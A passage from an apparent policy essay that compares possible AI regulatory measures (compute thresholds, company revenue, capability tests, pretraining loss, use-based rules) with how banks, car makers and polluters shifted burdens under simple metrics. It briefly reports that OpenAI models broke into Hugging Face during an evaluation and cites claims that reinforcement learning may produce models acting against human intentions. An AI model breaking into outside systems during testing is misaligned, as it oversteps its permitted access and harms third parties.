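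Supervisors had approved all these models. They examined each one separately, with too few defaults to reveal a pattern, and did not see the interest rates. Under Basel III, regulators have since limited banks' discretion and how far models can reduce required capital. Supervisors can also demand extra capital where a model may underestimate risk, and *Severity over quantity*, by the economists Beyer and Kund, studies what leads them to do so.

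### Silicon Valley Bank and the size line

American lawmakers also used a simple measure, total assets, to decide which banks to supervise most closely. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter requirements to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. The AI Act similarly combines a compute threshold with a power to designate models below it.

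Silicon Valley Bank had a little over $200 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term, government-backed bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose, and its customers, many of them technology companies with deposits above the insurance limit, rushed to withdraw. The bonds were very unlikely to default, so a measure of default risk would have shown little danger. The Basle Committee had discussed interest-rate risk in 1988 and left it for further study.

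The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and blamed the bank's board and managers first. It also found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough about those they found. According to KQED, the Federal Reserve also blamed 2019 changes that exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a shift towards less assertive supervision.

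The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* accepts the findings about managers and supervisors but disputes the blame placed on the 2018 reform, pointing instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the commentator bankregblog called the review's conclusions about weakened supervision its most interesting and its "most nebulous".

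The critics are right that supervisors found serious problems under the existing rules, and that a lower threshold would not have made them act on those findings. The review is also limited as evidence about the reform. Its leader, Michael Barr, had replaced the official who oversaw the 2019 changes, and his staff finished the work in under seven weeks. The Federal Reserve itself warned that a longer study could reach different conclusions. But higher interest rates affected every bank, so they explain when this one failed better than why it was so exposed. Most plausibly, the higher threshold removed some protection, and supervisors then failed to use the powers they still had.

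Banks between the old and new thresholds had saved compliance work. When one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed, the government protected all its depositors, and the deposit insurer recovered the cost through a special charge on other banks. Part of the burden therefore moved to competitors that had no say in how Silicon Valley Bank invested. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) describes the changes to supervision and regulation that Barr afterwards said the Federal Reserve had begun or still needed to make.

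A size threshold also gives banks a reason to manage their size. Under the 2010 rule, a bank with $49 billion in assets that bought a $2 billion rival would have faced stricter requirements for the whole $51 billion. It might have stopped growing, or bought a much larger rival so that the extra cost was small compared with its business. A bank could also keep assets but move them out of the official total, as large banks had already done to get around an accounting rule.

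After the Enron review, American accounting authorities told banks to include conduits on their balance sheets. This would have raised the assets counted in one of their capital tests. But a bank could leave a conduit out if it sold the conduit's expected loss to an outsider. The kinds of assets conduits held had rarely defaulted, so the expected loss was small, about 0.1% of a conduit's assets by one estimate. Thirteen banks reported restructuring conduits to avoid the rule. Citibank restructured two that held $93 billion, and less than $1 billion of conduit assets remained on its balance sheet. At 0.1%, it would have needed to sell only about $93 million of expected loss, while the risk of larger losses stayed with the bank.

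### What carries over to AI rules

Distillation is the closest parallel to a conduit, because the parent model's training compute stays out of the student's total. But conduits would have lost money without the capital saving, while developers have a reason to distill whatever the law requires, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Regulators therefore cannot treat distillation as a sign of evasion, even when it has the same effect on the compute count.

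Banking regulators also had better measurements to start from than AI regulators do. The Basle Committee built its standard around shareholders' equity partly because this was "wholly visible in the published accounts", which outside auditors check. Nobody audits a developer's compute total in the same way. If banks could rearrange audited balance sheets, AI developers probably have at least as much room to make favourable choices about compute.

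The German evidence gives reason for caution about replacing compute as a measure of risk with developers' own safety evaluations. Heim and Koessler's proposal to use evaluations to decide a model's safeguards is sensible in principle, but a developer that runs the evaluations and also bears the consequences of a bad result is in much the same position as the 45 German banks.

Behn and colleagues could find the banks' errors because borrowers default every year and the study covered about 238,000 loans under the new approach. Catastrophes from AI models are too rare for such a comparison. A developer could underestimate the chance of one for years without any evidence against its estimate, and the public might learn of the error only when a catastrophe happens.

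AI regulators have one advantage over bank regulators, because an outside evaluator can test the same model as its developer, as often as necessary and before release, while nobody can test a loan before making it. Officials could therefore use a version of the German method and compare the developer's results with the outsider's. If the developer's results were consistently more favourable, officials could spot a problem without waiting for an accident.

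This would work only if officials acted on the gap. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could examine the bank closely and had found weaknesses, but they still did too little. The AI Office, with its small evaluation team, could easily do the same. But even a badly measured bank has some capital to cover its losses, whatever their cause. The AI Act's model duties require no such reserve, so people harmed by an overlooked model would have to recover their losses through the courts.

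## What happened when environmental rules relied on simple measures?

Simple measures have shifted burdens in environmental law in ways lawmakers did not plan. This happened even though environmental regulators often have better measurements than bank supervisors, since an official can weigh a car or test the gas from a chimney.

### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan has had fuel economy standards since 1979, with targets that get easier in steps as cars get heavier. Under the standards that applied until 2008, the target was 13 km per litre for a car weighing 1,510 kg but only 10.5 km per litre for one weighing 1,520 kg. Each manufacturer had to meet its targets on average across the cars it sold, so it could comply by improving its engines or by adding enough weight to some models to qualify for an easier target.

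Adding weight to a car can make its fuel-economy target easier to meet. Okajima, Okajima and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Japan's Eco-Car Policies*, estimate that an extra 10 kg of insulation or reinforcement reduces a car's fuel economy by 0.1 to 0.2 km per litre, while crossing a weight step lowers its target by at least 0.5 km per litre.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that manufacturers made cars heavier in response. In their 2014 working paper, they used official data on every new model sold from 2001 to 2013 to count the versions in each 10 kg weight band. The bands at the steps held more than twice as many versions as the bands around them, whereas the counts should have risen and fallen smoothly if only engineering and buyers' tastes determined weight.

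Ito and Sallee estimated how many cars had gained weight by fitting a smooth curve to the number of versions in the weight bands away from the steps and treating any excess above the curve as a response to the rule. At 1,520 kg, there were 3.75 times as many versions as the curve predicted, and the extra ones had gained about 115 kg on average. They estimated that overall about 10% of vehicles had become heavier, by an average of 110 kg. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that no car moved up more than one step. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved with them, which is the best evidence that the rule was responsible.

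Supporters of weight-based standards said that Japan's fleet had not become heavier. The campaign group T&E replied, in *Japanese fleet gets heavier with weight-based standards*, that parking rules and tax benefits for the smallest cars had hidden the standards' effect. Many things influence a fleet's average weight, so the number of cars weighing exactly 1,520 kg is more useful evidence, because it is hard to think of a reason for it other than the rule.

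The extra weight also put pedestrians and people in other cars in more danger, though it protected the heavier cars' own occupants in a crash. Ito and Sallee multiplied the average weight gain by an estimate of the added risk of a death and by a standard value for a life. They got about $2,000 per affected car, or about $1 billion a year across roughly 500,000 such cars. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that the 10% of versions affected also made up 10% of the cars sold.

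Makers and buyers of small cars also bore more of the burden of saving fuel. Ito points out in *What is the Optimum Policy Design for Fuel Economy Compliance?* that people with higher incomes tend to own larger cars in both Japan and the United States, so easier targets for large cars may favour the better off.

Taxpayers paid too, because since 2009 Japan has cut taxes on cars that beat their target by a wide margin. Okajima and colleagues studied sales from 2005 to 2021 and found that cars whose makers had adjusted their weight gained 31% in relative market share. By their estimate, the adjustments added 102,771 sales of these cars, displaced only 3,707 sales of others, and caused 133,162 tons of extra carbon dioxide. The extra emissions are small for a market of about five million new cars a year, and the estimate depends on a model of what buyers would otherwise have done. The government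 was giving up revenue to reduce emissions, but this part of the spending increased them.

### The case for easier targets

Ito uses two cars to explain why a government might still vary the target. Suppose every car must reach 20 km per litre, and one car already gets 19 while another gets only 10. Each extra kilometre costs more than the last, so the final few are very expensive for the inefficient car. Improving each car by about five could save about as much fuel for less money. Targets that vary with weight or size come closer to this result and spread the work among makers of small and large cars.

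Ito and Sallee tested the argument by simulating costs in the Japanese market. Their weight-based standard was cheaper than a single target for all cars, even after counting the cost of distorting cars' weights. But it cost twice as much as a single target combined with credit trading, according to High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*. With a single target and trading, companies that beat the target can sell credits to those that fall short, so improvements are made where they are cheapest and no company gains by adding weight.

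The efficiency argument therefore works well for Japan, which did not allow trading between companies, but is weaker for the United States, which has allowed it since 2012 and still varies the target with vehicle size. Ito and Sallee also mention a political explanation. Some people think that the American design favoured Detroit's manufacturers over their Asian rivals, and that the European one favoured German companies over French and Italian ones.

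Weight is an especially awkward choice because making a car lighter is one of the main ways to save fuel, and a weight-based rule gives the lighter car a stricter target. American regulators therefore chose a car's footprint, the area between its four tyres. ICCT (2021) quotes their 2006 explanation that a footprint rule would encourage wider use of promising lightweight materials. But manufacturers can also enlarge a car's footprint to get an easier target, and an engineering study that Ito and Sallee cite predicted that they would.

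### A tonnage line written for other pollutants

The US Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds or expands a major source of air pollution. A source is major if it could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of plant. The applicant has to analyse the effects on air quality and use the best available control technology. A separate programme, Title V, also requires an operating permit for any source that could emit 100 tons a year.

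Congress used tons of emissions as a proxy for whether a source was a large industrial plant. A 1977 Senate report described the construction permits as reasonable for new power stations and steel mills but potentially unreasonable for a junior college's heating plant. The proxy worked for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, because few small sources emit hundreds of tons of them. It fails for carbon dioxide, because any large boiler emits far more of that gas than of the older pollutants. A 250-ton threshold for carbon dioxide would have covered office buildings, hotels and large shops.

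This became a practical problem after the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set greenhouse gas standards for cars, which took effect in January 2011, and concluded that they automatically brought the same gases into the permit programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014) gives the agency's estimates of what would have followed:

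| | Before | With greenhouse gases at 100 and 250 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits each year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sources that need operating permits | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered sources would have paid $147 billion for their permits, or about $24,000 each. The agency also expected ten-year permit delays for all applicants, including large plants.

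The EPA tried to solve the problem by raising the threshold. Its *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) began with plants that already needed permits for other pollutants. From July 2011, it added sources that could emit at least 100,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year, up to 1,000 times the threshold in the Clean Air Act. The agency promised to consider including smaller sources later, but ruled out any below 50,000 tons before April 2016. It argued that Congress could not have intended the Act to be read literally, because the results would be absurd and officials could not administer them.

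In June 2014, the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's new number by five votes to four. Justice Scalia's opinion held that an agency may interpret unclear words in a law but may not replace a clear figure with one it prefers. The EPA also could not have left small sources alone, because the Act lets private citizens sue a source that has no permit, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day. The majority kept the thresholds of 100 and 250 tons and decided that "any air pollutant" did not include greenhouse gases for this purpose.

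Justice Breyer, writing for the other four, agreed that 250 tons was far too low for carbon dioxide. He would have read "any source" to exclude small emitters, which would have kept very large ones in the programme. He argued that Congress had chosen the figure to spare small sources, and that the majority was using it to exempt a whole class of dangerous pollutants. His account of the figure's purpose was better, but the majority reasonably worried about an agency that planned to decide, step by step, how many of several million sources to regulate.

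The ruling changed less than this disagreement suggests. By seven votes to two, the Court let the EPA require greenhouse gas controls at plants that already needed a construction permit because of other pollutants. These plants produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from American stationary sources, and the plants the EPA had wanted to add produced about 3%. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, Scalia said in court that the agency was getting "almost everything it wanted". The ruling spared large plants that emit a lot of carbon dioxide and little else, while plants with the same carbon dioxide emissions and more sulphur dioxide still had to control both.

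The EPA removed the rejected provisions from its regulations in August 2015 and created a way to cancel permits it had issued under them. The Court had also noted that the agency's 75,000-ton minimum for plants already in the programme was not based on any finding about which emissions are trivial. The agency proposed a new minimum in 2016.

### Converting methane into carbon dioxide

Climate policy has to add up gases that behave differently. Carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries. Methane, which comes from sources such as cattle and leaking gas wells, traps much more heat per ton but breaks down in about 12 years on average. Officials usually multiply each ton of methane by its global warming potential, which is how much heat a ton traps over a chosen period compared with a ton of carbon dioxide.

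The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published in 2021, puts this figure at about 27 to 30 over 100 years and about 80 to 83 over 20 years. The higher figure in each pair is for methane from fossil fuels. Both periods are scientifically legitimate, and the choice between them depends on how much weight a government gives to warming in the next few decades. It also changes who has to do the most. Suppose a cattle business and a gas producer each emit 100 tons of methane a year, and a cement works emits 3,000 tons of carbon dioxide:

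| | Tons of carbon dioxide equivalent over 100 years | Share | Tons over 20 years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle business | 2,700 | 31% | 8,000 | 41% |
| Gas producer | 3,000 | 34% | 8,300 | 43% |
| Cement works | 3,000 | 34% | 3,000 | 16% |

If the government divides the cost of a climate programme in proportion to these totals, switching to the 20-year figure more than halves the cement works' share, and the cattle business and the gas producer pay the difference, even though nobody's emissions have changed.

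A newer method called GWP* has caused a sharper dispute. Researchers proposed it in 2016 because the usual conversion describes future temperatures poorly. A herd of constant size mostly replaces methane that is breaking down, so it adds little further warming, whereas a power station's carbon dioxide accumulates. GWP* therefore counts the change in methane emissions, normally over 20 years:

carbon dioxide equivalent = (change in yearly methane emissions ÷ 20) × 100 × 100-year warming potential

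For example, a rich country might emit 100 tons of methane a year, down from 110 twenty years ago, while a poor one emits 30 tons, up from 20. The usual method multiplies current emissions by 27, which gives 2,700 tons of CO2 equivalent for the rich country and 810 for the poor one. GWP* gives minus 1,350 tons for the rich country and plus 1,350 for the poor one.

Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, showed that the same reversal happens with real data. They accept that GWP* tracks temperature well for the world as a whole. Applied to single countries, they argue, it amounts to "grandfathering", which means that a country's past pollution becomes its allowance for the future. These are some of their figures for methane in 2015, in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per person:

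| | Usual 100-year method | GWP* |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 |
| Ireland | 3.2 | −2.1 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Senegal | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In Rogelj and Schleussner's comparison of 11 countries and regions, GWP* moves Australia from third place to joint last, although its actual methane emissions per person are about five times the EU's. The result also depends on the starting point. When they compared each country with zero, or with an equal share per person of a global total, New Zealand's figure rose as high as 40 tons.

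Negative totals could become a loophole. If New Zealand halved its methane emissions between 2015 and 2035, it would receive credits under GWP* for extra carbon dioxide equal to about two and a half years of its 2015 emissions. A country could use such credits itself or sell them to others whose targets assume the usual method. Rogelj and Schleussner conclude that governments should use GWP* only for global totals.

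Cain, Shine and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop GWP*, disputed this in *Comment on 'Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics'* (2021), and Rogelj and Schleussner (2021) published a rebuttal in the same journal. Much of the difficulty comes from using one number for two purposes. GWP* gives a good estimate of how much a country's methane will change the temperature from now on. It cannot determine what share of emissions cuts that country should make, because that depends on whether it should be held responsible for warming it has already caused. Rogelj and Schleussner are right that putting GWP* into national targets would settle that question in favour of past emitters without an open debate. But the usual method is also biased, since it treats a steady herd's methane as if it kept accumulating.

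### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer's incentive is the opposite of a Japanese car maker's, because more compute brings stricter duties. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it by 6% and avoid the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk. So small a cut would weaken the model very little, although Heim and Koessler's point that evasion produces a weaker model is convincing for large cuts.

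Officials could look for this behaviour as Ito and Sallee did, by checking whether models cluster just below the line. They would need many models and accurate figures. Japan's data covered more than 1,100 car versions a year, while far fewer AI models have passed 10^25 FLOP. The margin of error the European Commission allows would also make any cluster harder to detect. The method is more likely to work at the lower line of 10^23, where there are hundreds of models.

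The Clean Air Act's 250-ton threshold resembles a compute threshold that lawmakers set for the most advanced models and that ordinary models later cross. The EPA could not change its number and California's officials cannot change theirs, but the European Commission may amend the EU's. Raising the 250-ton threshold would have solved most of the EPA's problem, which was that the rule covered too many small sources. Raising a compute threshold would also exempt more of the dangerous models. The EPA could still regulate the sources of 83% of emissions because they were already covered for other pollutants, and California has no equivalent.

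Some AI rules that look like accounting closely parallel the methane dispute. When the Commission left the parent model's training compute out of a distilled model's total, it also decided that a company learning from someone else's expensive model should start from zero. The EU's exemption for high-risk systems already on sale is straightforward grandfathering.

Credit trading, Ito's preferred remedy for cars, has no obvious counterpart in AI. It works for cars because saving a litre of fuel helps the climate equally whichever car saves it. But Arden could not make its dangerous model safer by paying Brill to run extra tests on a harmless one.

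## Would a different measure share the burden better?

Lawmakers could replace compute with the size of the company, tests of what a model can do, a training statistic called pretraining loss, or the purpose the model is used for. Each alternative would move work from some companies to others. The experience of banks and car makers suggests comparing measures by which companies they cover, who pays for the measurement, who can influence the result, and how early officials can get the result.

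| Measure | Whom it catches | Who pays to measure | Who can influence the result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Companies with large training runs | The developer, at little cost | The developer, within the counting rules | Before training |
| Company size | Companies with high revenue | Almost nobody, since the accounts already exist | The company, to a limited degree | Once a year |
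| Capability tests | Developers of capable models | The developer or the state, for each model tested | Whoever designs and runs the tests | After training |
| Pretraining loss | Developers with the best base models | The developer, at little cost | The developer, easily | During training |
| Use | Makers and users of products in sensitive fields | Each of those companies | The seller, through its terms, and the user | When the product goes into use |

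### Company size

California's SB 53 already uses company size as a second filter, reserving its heavier duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The usual argument for such a filter is that compliance has fixed costs. Suppose a testing programme costs $2 million whoever runs it. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 20% for one that earns $10 million. If the smaller company has 10,000 customers, it would have to charge each $200 more to recover the cost, while a company with 10 million customers could charge each 20 cents more. A uniform duty can therefore protect the largest developers from competition, even if lawmakers wrote it with those developers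 in mind.

However, revenue is a poor guide to what a frontier developer can afford. Renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. A laboratory that pays for such a run with its investors' money can also afford $2 million for tests, even if it sells nothing. The same tests would add nearly 30% to the cost of a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and would cost nearly 30 times as much as a run at 10^23. Spending on AI development would distinguish these developers better than revenue does, and New York's first RAISE bill used something close to it.

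The AI Act has no revenue test for models. Under Recital 109, small providers should have simpler ways to comply, but a small company with a systemic-risk model still owes all the systemic-risk duties. Small makers of high-risk systems get more help. They can file shorter technical documentation, and Article 99 limits their fines to a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower. Once the high-risk rules apply, a software company with a turnover of €10 million will risk a fine of at most €300,000 for breaching its duties as a provider, while a model developer with the same turnover already risks €15 million.

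*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover developers, chosen mainly by size, instead of particular models or uses. Such a law could extend a company's duties to everything it builds, including distilled models, models it never releases, and the Claude models that fall below California's compute threshold. Disputes about utilisation or discarded data would matter much less. Auditors already check large companies' accounts, and because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, a company could not avoid its duties by splitting itself in two. Unlike banks, which could gain by staying under an asset threshold, an AI company would usually lose more by turning away customers to stay small than it saved on compliance.

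A pure size test would miss small companies with dangerous models. Corby, the hypothetical developer whose efficient model is as dangerous as Arden's, might earn $10 million a year and would have no duties. The test also reacts slowly. A laboratory that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would become a large developer only in 2028. Revenue can also be a poor guide to how many people use a model, because a developer earns little from weights that people download for free. Foreign companies are even harder to cover. SB 53 does not exempt them, but a foreign developer with a very capable open-weight model and modest revenue would fall below the revenue line, and one with high revenue but no assets in California would have little to fear from the state's courts.

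Company size also matters for penalties. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and a much smaller share for companies well above it. The maximum is also half the cost of the hypothetical testing programme, so a company that had promised such tests in its safety framework might find it cheaper to skip them once. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, which avoids this problem for large companies.

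*Trust but Verify* treats the choice of which companies to cover as still open while California implements SB 53. The law now combines size with compute, so a company can avoid the heavier duties by falling below either line. A law that applied those duties to any company above *either* line would cover Anthropic's smaller models and a rich laboratory without customers, although it would still miss Corby.

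### Capability tests

Regulating models based on tests of what they can do would cover Corby and exempt Brill, whose model crosses the compute threshold but is harmless. This is the fairest of the four alternatives in principle, but somebody has to test every model to find the few dangerous ones.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024 after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, set out a two-stage design to avoid this. Officials first set a compute threshold between the current generation of models and the next. Developers above it test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Officials restrict only the models whose results show a danger, and if they find none, they raise the threshold. Transformer warned that testing every new model would be "a death knell for many startups", but gave no figure for the cost.

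This argument assumed that the models trained with the most compute would be the most capable, which was generally true in 2024 but is now much less reliable. Transformer partly anticipated the problem, noting that versions of SB 1047 would also have covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Officials would need an inexpensive way to find such models.

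Suppose it costs €50,000 to run a standard set of benchmarks (fixed tests that many models take), and only models with high scores go on to a full assessment. The table applies this to the four hypothetical developers, but with 100 harmless small developers like Dunster. As before, a full assessment costs €1 million, the extra duties cost €3 million, and a dangerous model without them causes €20 million of expected harm.

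| Rule (costs in € million) | Arden and Brill | Corby | 100 Dunsters | Harm to the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment above the compute line only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Full assessment of every model | 5 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 109 |
| Compute line, plus a cheap screen below it | 5 | 4.05 | 5 | 0 | 14.05 |
| The same, if the screen misses Corby half the time | 5 | 2.05 | 5 | 10 | 22.05 |

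The screen is worth having even if it misses Corby half the time. Its weakness is false alarms, since each Dunster it wrongly flags adds €1 million to the total cost. With 11 false alarms, a screen that always caught Corby would cost slightly more than the compute line alone. A regulator or research group could run the screen itself on any model it can use, in which case the Dunsters would pay nothing.

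Epoch AI already publishes something similar, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set the threshold at 155, the developer could argue that the model was below it and officials could argue that it was above. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that many have become obsolete while pretraining loss has held up well. A general score can also miss a narrow danger, such as one posed by a small model trained only on biological data.

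Full assessments have different weaknesses. Results arrive after the company has paid for the training, and its staff may already be using the model. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in finding little risk, as German banks did when their own estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. Outsiders cannot test a model without access to it, so Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants independent auditors to work inside the laboratories. Testing can also burden third parties, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

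The two-stage design is still the best use of tests, because it limits the expensive ones to models that show some sign of danger. It needs another criterion to bring in models below the compute threshold, and someone other than the developer should run at least part of the second stage.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist recommended that developers use pretraining loss, which is available sooner than test results, to compare their models and agree on safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

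During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. To measure its loss, a developer gives it text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that came next. Lower loss means better prediction. On the usual scale, a model that always gave the correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of about 0.92, and one that gave it a 50% chance would have about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same quantity in a different form.

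Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. Companies would make this commitment among themselves, but a legislature could adopt the same measure.

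Loss has a large advantage over compute as a way to share the burden. Better training methods let Corby use less compute, but they do not make its model worse at predicting text, so a limit on loss could still cover the model. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a personal comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). They called loss a much better basis for limits than compute because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. Loss is also easy to measure, and a developer can watch it fall during training.

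The published figures are hard to use in a law, however. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. From these results, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that different data and ways of dividing text into tokens produce different scores. Anthropic also measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shape of the two companies' curves but not their height. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the leading companies.

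Kaplan replied to the proposal on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but gave three reasons against basing a limit on loss.

His first objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

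His second reason is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model any weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing that letter, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might have ordinary reasons to change how it divides text into tokens or what it trains the model to predict, and auditors could struggle to decide what counts as cheating. A developer that evades a compute limit by a wide margin normally ends up with a less capable model, whereas this kind of evasion would sacrifice almost no capability.

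The third is that if limits apply only to pre-training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

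Each type of limit would bind different laboratories:

| Limit | Whom it would bind first | Who would keep room to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at 10^26 FLOP | Companies with the largest training runs | Companies with efficient methods, including Anthropic for most of its 2026 models |
| Loss on a shared test, near today's lowest level | On present evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies behind them, and any company that improves an existing base model by reinforcement learning |
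| Loss relative to each company's own best model | Every company, at its current level | The leaders, who would keep their advantage over the rest |
| Capability score after all training | The company with the highest-scoring model, released or not | Companies behind it |

OpenAI and Anthropic appear in the second row because both have disclosed unreleased models beyond their public ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes three unreleased models on Anthropic's chart, from August, September and November, the last with a much lower loss than the others. Google had published no comparable curve by the end of November, when Don't Worry About the Vase called on it to publish one, so outsiders could not tell how soon a limit would constrain Google.

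Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, a limit on loss would by itself at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that this can be assumed. Larsen and colleagues worry that existing base models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and could use them all at once if it ended. They still favour the limit as a first step.

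Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit on loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki includes other measurements and acknowledges that loss misses progress outside pre-training. The relative importance of pre-training also keeps changing. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that AI laws assumed continued progress through pre-training just as that progress might be stalling. OpenAI's curve supports him up to late 2025, since GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, but loss then began to fall quickly. Lawmakers who had dropped pre-training from their rules in 2025 would have missed the change. Tracking loss alongside capability scores would take little effort and would show whether progress was coming from pre-training or elsewhere.

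### Rules based on use

The remaining option is to regulate what people do with a model. Colorado's 2024 law, which Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe in *Beyond FLOPs*, covers AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision" in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Utah and Texas also chose rules based on use, as did the EU for high-risk systems. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill like Colorado's, citing economic growth.

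Many harms depend more on how a model is used than on the model itself. A weak model can reject job applicants unfairly, and Dunster's harmless model may need attention once somebody builds it into a hospital's triage tool. The employer or hospital also knows things the developer cannot, such as who applies and whether a person reads the rejected CVs. Rules based on use leave developers free to choose any training method. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that a compute threshold might lead a company to stop training early and sell a model that makes more errors.

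The main drawback is that these rules give much of the work to the companies that know least about the model. Many employers might each check the same CV-ranking program for bias, although its maker could do much of that work once. Companies that build on an undocumented open model duplicate work in the same way. Employers still have to do some checks themselves, because a program can treat one employer's applicants fairly and another's unfairly. The EU reduces the duplication by giving most of the testing to the company that sells the system, but that company can then write terms that exclude the risky uses.

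Rules based on use also fail when the user is a criminal or when there is no user. Somebody who uses a model to write malware will not file an assessment first, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. Transformer concedes that compute thresholds, by contrast, are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias. Replacing one kind of rule with the other would therefore leave a different group unprotected, for example rejected job applicants instead of the victims of a cyberattack.

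### Who proposes which measure

The companies that these measures would cover also help choose them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. The table shows where the proposers and supporters of each measure discussed here would stand under it.

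| Measure | Proposer or supporter | Position under the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Neither would have duties as an individual. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which the measure would cover. |
| Compute with a revenue test | California's legislature, with Anthropic's endorsement | Anthropic is above the revenue line, and most of its 2026 models are below the compute line. |
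| Compute first, then tests | Heim and Koessler; Transformer | Researchers and a publication, with no frontier models to test. |
| Pretraining loss with other measurements | Pachocki, of OpenAI | OpenAI has an unreleased model with lower loss than its best public one, so a limit near today's level would bind it. |
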